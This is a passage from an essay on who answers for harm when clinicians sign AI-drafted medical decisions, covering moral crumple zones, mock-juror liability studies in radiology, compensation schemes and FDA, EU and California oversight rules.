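2. Software can't answer for anything, because it has no money, no licence to lose and no conscience.
3. So a person must stand behind every decision.
4. The clinician is the best candidate, since she has training, a licence and insurance, and the patient knows who she is.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias warned that machines that learn could create a "responsibility gap". The maker or operator of an ordinary machine can usually predict what it will do, so we can fairly blame them when it goes wrong. A machine that learns may do things that neither of them could have predicted, which leaves no one we can fairly blame. A clinician's signature on the machine's decision seems to fill this gap.

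Answering for harm can mean explaining what happened, paying compensation, preventing a repeat or accepting punishment, and one person needn't do all of this. If software renewed a drug because it couldn't read a hospital's letter, the developer can best explain the fault and fix it in every clinic. An insurer can pay the compensation. The clinician who signed the renewal can't repair the software, but she may be the right person to talk to the family.

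Even if a person must be responsible for every decision, they don't have to approve each one. Physicians are already responsible for refills that nurses issue under standing orders.

### Blame without control

The argument also assumes that the clinician could have prevented the harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which people blamed an operator who had little control over an automated system. The operator serves as a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and protecting the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

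Naughton's *Moral crumple zones* applies the idea to the safety driver of an Uber test car. The car was driving itself in March 2018 when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

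Vasquez was partly to blame because she had been streaming a television show on her phone. But Uber had relied on one person to stay alert for hours in a car that rarely needed her, and Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier that people do this badly. Blaming Vasquez alone ignores the decisions that made her mistake both likely and fatal.

A physician who signs 200 drafts an hour may be in a similar position. She should answer for ignoring the hospital's letter if she had it and two minutes to read it. But if she had only 18 seconds and no letter, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the quota and whoever sold the clinic software that had no access to letters. A record of what was on her screen, and for how long, would help a court determine which happened.

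Clinicians could abuse lack of time as a defence, since nearly all of them are short of it. A physician who knows she can't check 200 drafts an hour, but signs them anyway, misleads patients and pharmacists who think she has checked them. She bears some responsibility for misleading them, even if she couldn't have caught the error. But she might lose her job if she refused to sign, so the hospital bears more responsibility.

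### Two lawsuits

To win an American malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful clinician would have done, and that this caused the harm.

Suppose first that the system is right and the physician overrides it. The software flags a very high potassium reading and recommends stopping lisinopril. The physician suspects a false alarm, because blood cells that burst in the sample tube can raise the reading. She renews the drug without repeating the test, and the patient's heart stops. Her suspicion was reasonable, but a second blood test would have shown whether the reading was accurate. The patient's lawyer can show the jury that she overrode the software's warning, and the developer faces little risk of liability.

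Suppose a hospital stops a patient's lisinopril after a kidney injury, but the prescribing software doesn't have access to the hospital's letter and drafts a renewal. The physician signs it in 18 seconds, and the patient's kidneys fail. The physician can't easily defend herself by blaming the software, because the law expects her to use her own judgement. The developer will point to her signature and argue that its product only gave advice.

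The "learned intermediary" doctrine may give the developer a second defence. In most American states, makers of prescription drugs and many devices can meet their duty to warn patients by warning the physician. If courts extended the doctrine to this software, a warning in the manual about unread letters might protect the developer. The patient could still sue the hospital as the physician's employer, or for how it organised her work.

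The physician is an obvious defendant in both lawsuits, although she really weighed the evidence only when she overrode the potassium warning.

### What mock jurors decide

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how ordinary people would judge such cases. They showed each person in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios. In each scenario, an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard treatment, the physician either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

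When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, participants were not similarly lenient toward physicians who rejected the advice and provided standard care. The AI's advice therefore seems to have offset some of the protection physicians normally get from providing standard care.

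Legal scholars had expected custom to matter more. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that the law shields physicians who follow the standard of care. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports their conclusion that the safest use of AI is to confirm what a physician already planned to do. Using AI only for confirmation would waste much of a better system's value, because the system can improve a decision only by recommending something different. The experiment suggests that physicians who follow unusual advice may be legally safer than they think, at least with jurors.

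Radiologists who disagree with AI have more reason to worry about liability. In 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a description of a lawsuit in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. The figures below come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, which sells AI for radiology.

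| Participants who held the radiologist liable | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing something the AI finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

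When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share who blamed the radiologist for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. This reaction is sensible, because a radiologist who never dismissed such a flag would send many healthy people for more tests. A jury that didn't know the false alarm rate might think it reckless to ignore any flag.

The order of work also affects how jurors assign blame. In a follow-up study from March 2026, mock jurors again considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault if she had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if she had read it twice. The patient was no better off, so jurors apparently gave her credit for care. The second reading takes time, which the hospital may have bought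 the software to save. Turning on the software's marks only at the end, as in the Swedish screening trial, is a quicker alternative.

All of these participants read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with each other. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but clinicians and their insurers still act on what they think a jury might do.

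### How the fear of lawsuits changes decisions

A radiologist may be legally safest accepting every flag the software raises, even if the extra scans do more harm than good. Suppose she doubts 1,000 flags, and 20 of them turn out to be real. If she dismisses them all, she misses 20 diagnoses, and the flag will count against her in each lawsuit. If she orders another scan for all 1,000 patients, she misses none of the 20, and hardly any of the 980 people scanned needlessly will sue.

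The radiologist also has little legal reason to question the software when it calls a scan normal, because jurors treated radiologists more leniently when the AI had missed the same abnormality. Fear of lawsuits therefore encourages her to agree with the software whether it calls a scan normal or abnormal. This could strengthen automation bias, and it would discourage good overrides as well as bad ones.

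A hospital could reduce the effect by recording the software's false alarm rate and the clinician's reason for each override. A clinician who overrode the system carefully but turned out to be wrong would then have a defence.

### Could malpractice law push clinicians out?

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), the law professors Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau argued that malpractice law could eventually make clinicians hand diagnosis over to machines. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

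1. The standard of care changes as better methods become available.
2. Once a system clearly diagnoses better than physicians, a careful physician will be expected to use it.
3. A physician who rejects its answer and is wrong will then be hard to defend, so hospitals and insurers will press her to accept it.
4. Hospitals will see little reason to keep paying physicians to make diagnoses that they rarely dare to change.
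5. Physicians will lose the skill, and there will be fewer independent human diagnoses with which to train and check later systems.

American courts have sometimes required a better method before most of an industry adopted it. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, two tugboats were caught in a storm, and a court held their owner liable because they lacked working radios that could have received the weather forecast, even though few tugs carried them.

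This seems to contradict Price and his colleagues' claim that the law encourages physicians to stick to standard care. Both could be right, because a physician has reason to be wary of AI while its use is unusual and just as much reason to follow it once its use is standard. The mock jurors judged radiologists who dismissed correct flags harshly, which suggests that the pressure to follow AI could begin before its use becomes standard.

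Losing human diagnoses would matter most where no better evidence exists. Whether a clinician or a system reads a mammogram, a biopsy can show if the reading was correct, and a cancer registry can reveal a missed tumour. But for many psychiatric diagnoses, clinicians' judgement is the main evidence. Having clinicians regularly diagnose a random sample of patients without the system's help would preserve some of that evidence.

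Froomkin and colleagues would instead change malpractice law to require meaningful participation by a physician. That would keep physicians employed and in practice, but it would harm patients if the physicians' participation made diagnoses worse. It could also create more moral crumple zones if nobody measured what the physicians contributed.

### Paying for harm without blaming the clinician

Making developers liable would place the cost on those who can fix the software for everyone. In the United States, patients usually have to prove that a product was defective, which is difficult when a model is right 99% of the time and nobody can say why it failed in a particular case. From 9 December 2026, new European Union rules on product liability explicitly cover software. They let courts presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively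 hard to prove.

A developer who fears lawsuits over missed dangers may make the software flag almost everything, which leads to alert fatigue. The developer may also require a clinician's signature to share the blame. One fault can harm patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, so a small company might go bankrupt before compensating them all.

Insurance can solve the bankruptcy problem if insurers can price the risk. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had obtained a malpractice policy covering its AI. But the risk is hard to price, because 250 renewals without a serious error are compatible with any error rate from zero to about 1.2%. If a serious error cost $200,000 on average, the fair premium could be anywhere from almost nothing to $2,400 per renewal, for a service that charges $4. Insurers pay only for harm that patients discover and claim for, so a low premium doesn't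 prove that a system is safe.

No-fault compensation pays injured patients without requiring them to prove negligence. New Zealand has covered treatment injuries this way for decades, and Sweden covers avoidable ones. This suits AI well because patients don't have to work out whether the physician, the hospital or the developer was at fault. It may also leave clinicians freer to disagree with software. The Swedish radiologists who often dismissed the software's highest-risk flags had less reason to fear a lawsuit than American radiologists do, but there is no evidence that this explains their decisions.

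Under a no-fault scheme, someone still has to decide whether the treatment caused the injury, which is hardest for a late diagnosis because the patient was already ill. No-fault schemes can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. One remedy is charging each developer according to its record. If serious injuries cost an average of $200,000 each, the developer of a system that seriously harmed one patient in 100,000 renewals would pay $2 per renewal. At a rate of one in 1,000, the developer would pay $200 per renewal, and the system would probably leave the market. The scheme's administrators would need to search hospital records for harm instead of waiting for claims.

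### What the rules require in December 2026

A 2016 American law exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a potassium result in the patient's record. It must support a health professional, not a patient. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

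Software for urgent decisions can't meet the last condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a proper review. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can avoid FDA oversight, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't. In the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, two FDA officials link this to automation bias, which they say increases when people must act urgently (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

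The FDA's 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single answer, such as one antibiotic, instead of a list. Such software still doesn't meet all the conditions, but the FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer stance within the same overall approach.

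The exemption requires a professional to be present and have the opportunity for control, but it doesn't require proof that she uses it. The guidance recommends describing the software's data, methods and test results in plain language, which helps only clinicians who have time to read it. Because the guidance's urgency criterion applies to the medical decision rather than the clinic's workload, a refill tool could qualify even if nurses have only 18 seconds per draft. The FDA could ask developers to test how many deliberately inserted errors clinicians catch at a realistic pace. Software that sends renewals straight to a pharmacy couldn't use this exemption, because no professional reviews its recommendations.

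Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring effective control. Providers of high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention giving them enough time, though "support" could include that. Neither article requires a clinician to approve each decision, so a clinician on the loop could be enough.

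These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. Most will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. The law that delayed them, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also allows the European Commission to limit duties under the AI Act where product-specific law already gives equal protection.

Article 14 of the AI Act may never apply directly to medical devices. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that a separate proposal would exempt devices from the Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission reimposed some of them. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted on its position on that proposal. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the Act could create new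 risks for patients.

If Article 14 applies, the organisations that certify medical devices would check compliance as part of their normal assessment, according to Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*. They could confirm that a device has a working override and clear instructions. To find out whether clinicians in a particular hospital can use them, someone would have to inspect the hospital's staffing and have reviewers judge a sample of its overrides.

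California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers insurers that use software to decide whether care is medically necessary. Software may approve a request, but only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on these grounds. That person must first consider the patient's history and circumstances and the treating clinician's recommendation. The stricter rule for denials is sensible, because a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

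SB 1120 requires more than a signature, but an insurer could treat a signature as enough. In 2023 ProPublica reported that physicians at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. The law lets California regulators inspect insurers' software. They could also check how long reviewers spend on each denial and how often independent physicians overturn those denials on appeal. Patients who appeal aren't typical, so regulators should have some unappealed denials reviewed too.

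In January 2025 the Arizona congressman David Schweikert introduced H.R. 238, which would let AI qualify under federal law as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs. A state would have to authorise this by statute, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or authorise the system. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The FDA had authorised no generative device by September, so the bill would not immediately help services that rely on language models.

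| Rule | Must a clinician be present? | Must she have effective control? | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption for decision software | Yes, to receive the recommendation | She must be able to review it, but nobody has to show that she does | Insert errors at the clinic's normal pace |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (not yet applied to devices) | Someone must oversee the system, but not approve each case | Yes, through design, training and authority | Inspect staffing and review overrides blind |
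| California SB 1120 | Yes, for denials, delays and changes | Partly, since she must consider the patient's case | Time per denial, and independent review of a sample |
| H.R. 238 (proposed) | No | No | FDA review before use, and whatever the state requires |

H.R. 238 doesn't treat a clinician's signature as a guarantee of control, but it also doesn't specify who would pay if an AI prescription harmed a patient. A state that authorised such prescriptions should settle this in the same statute, for instance by requiring the developer to carry enough insurance or pay into a compensation fund. Otherwise, an injured patient could have no physician to sue, and the developer could have no money to pay compensation.
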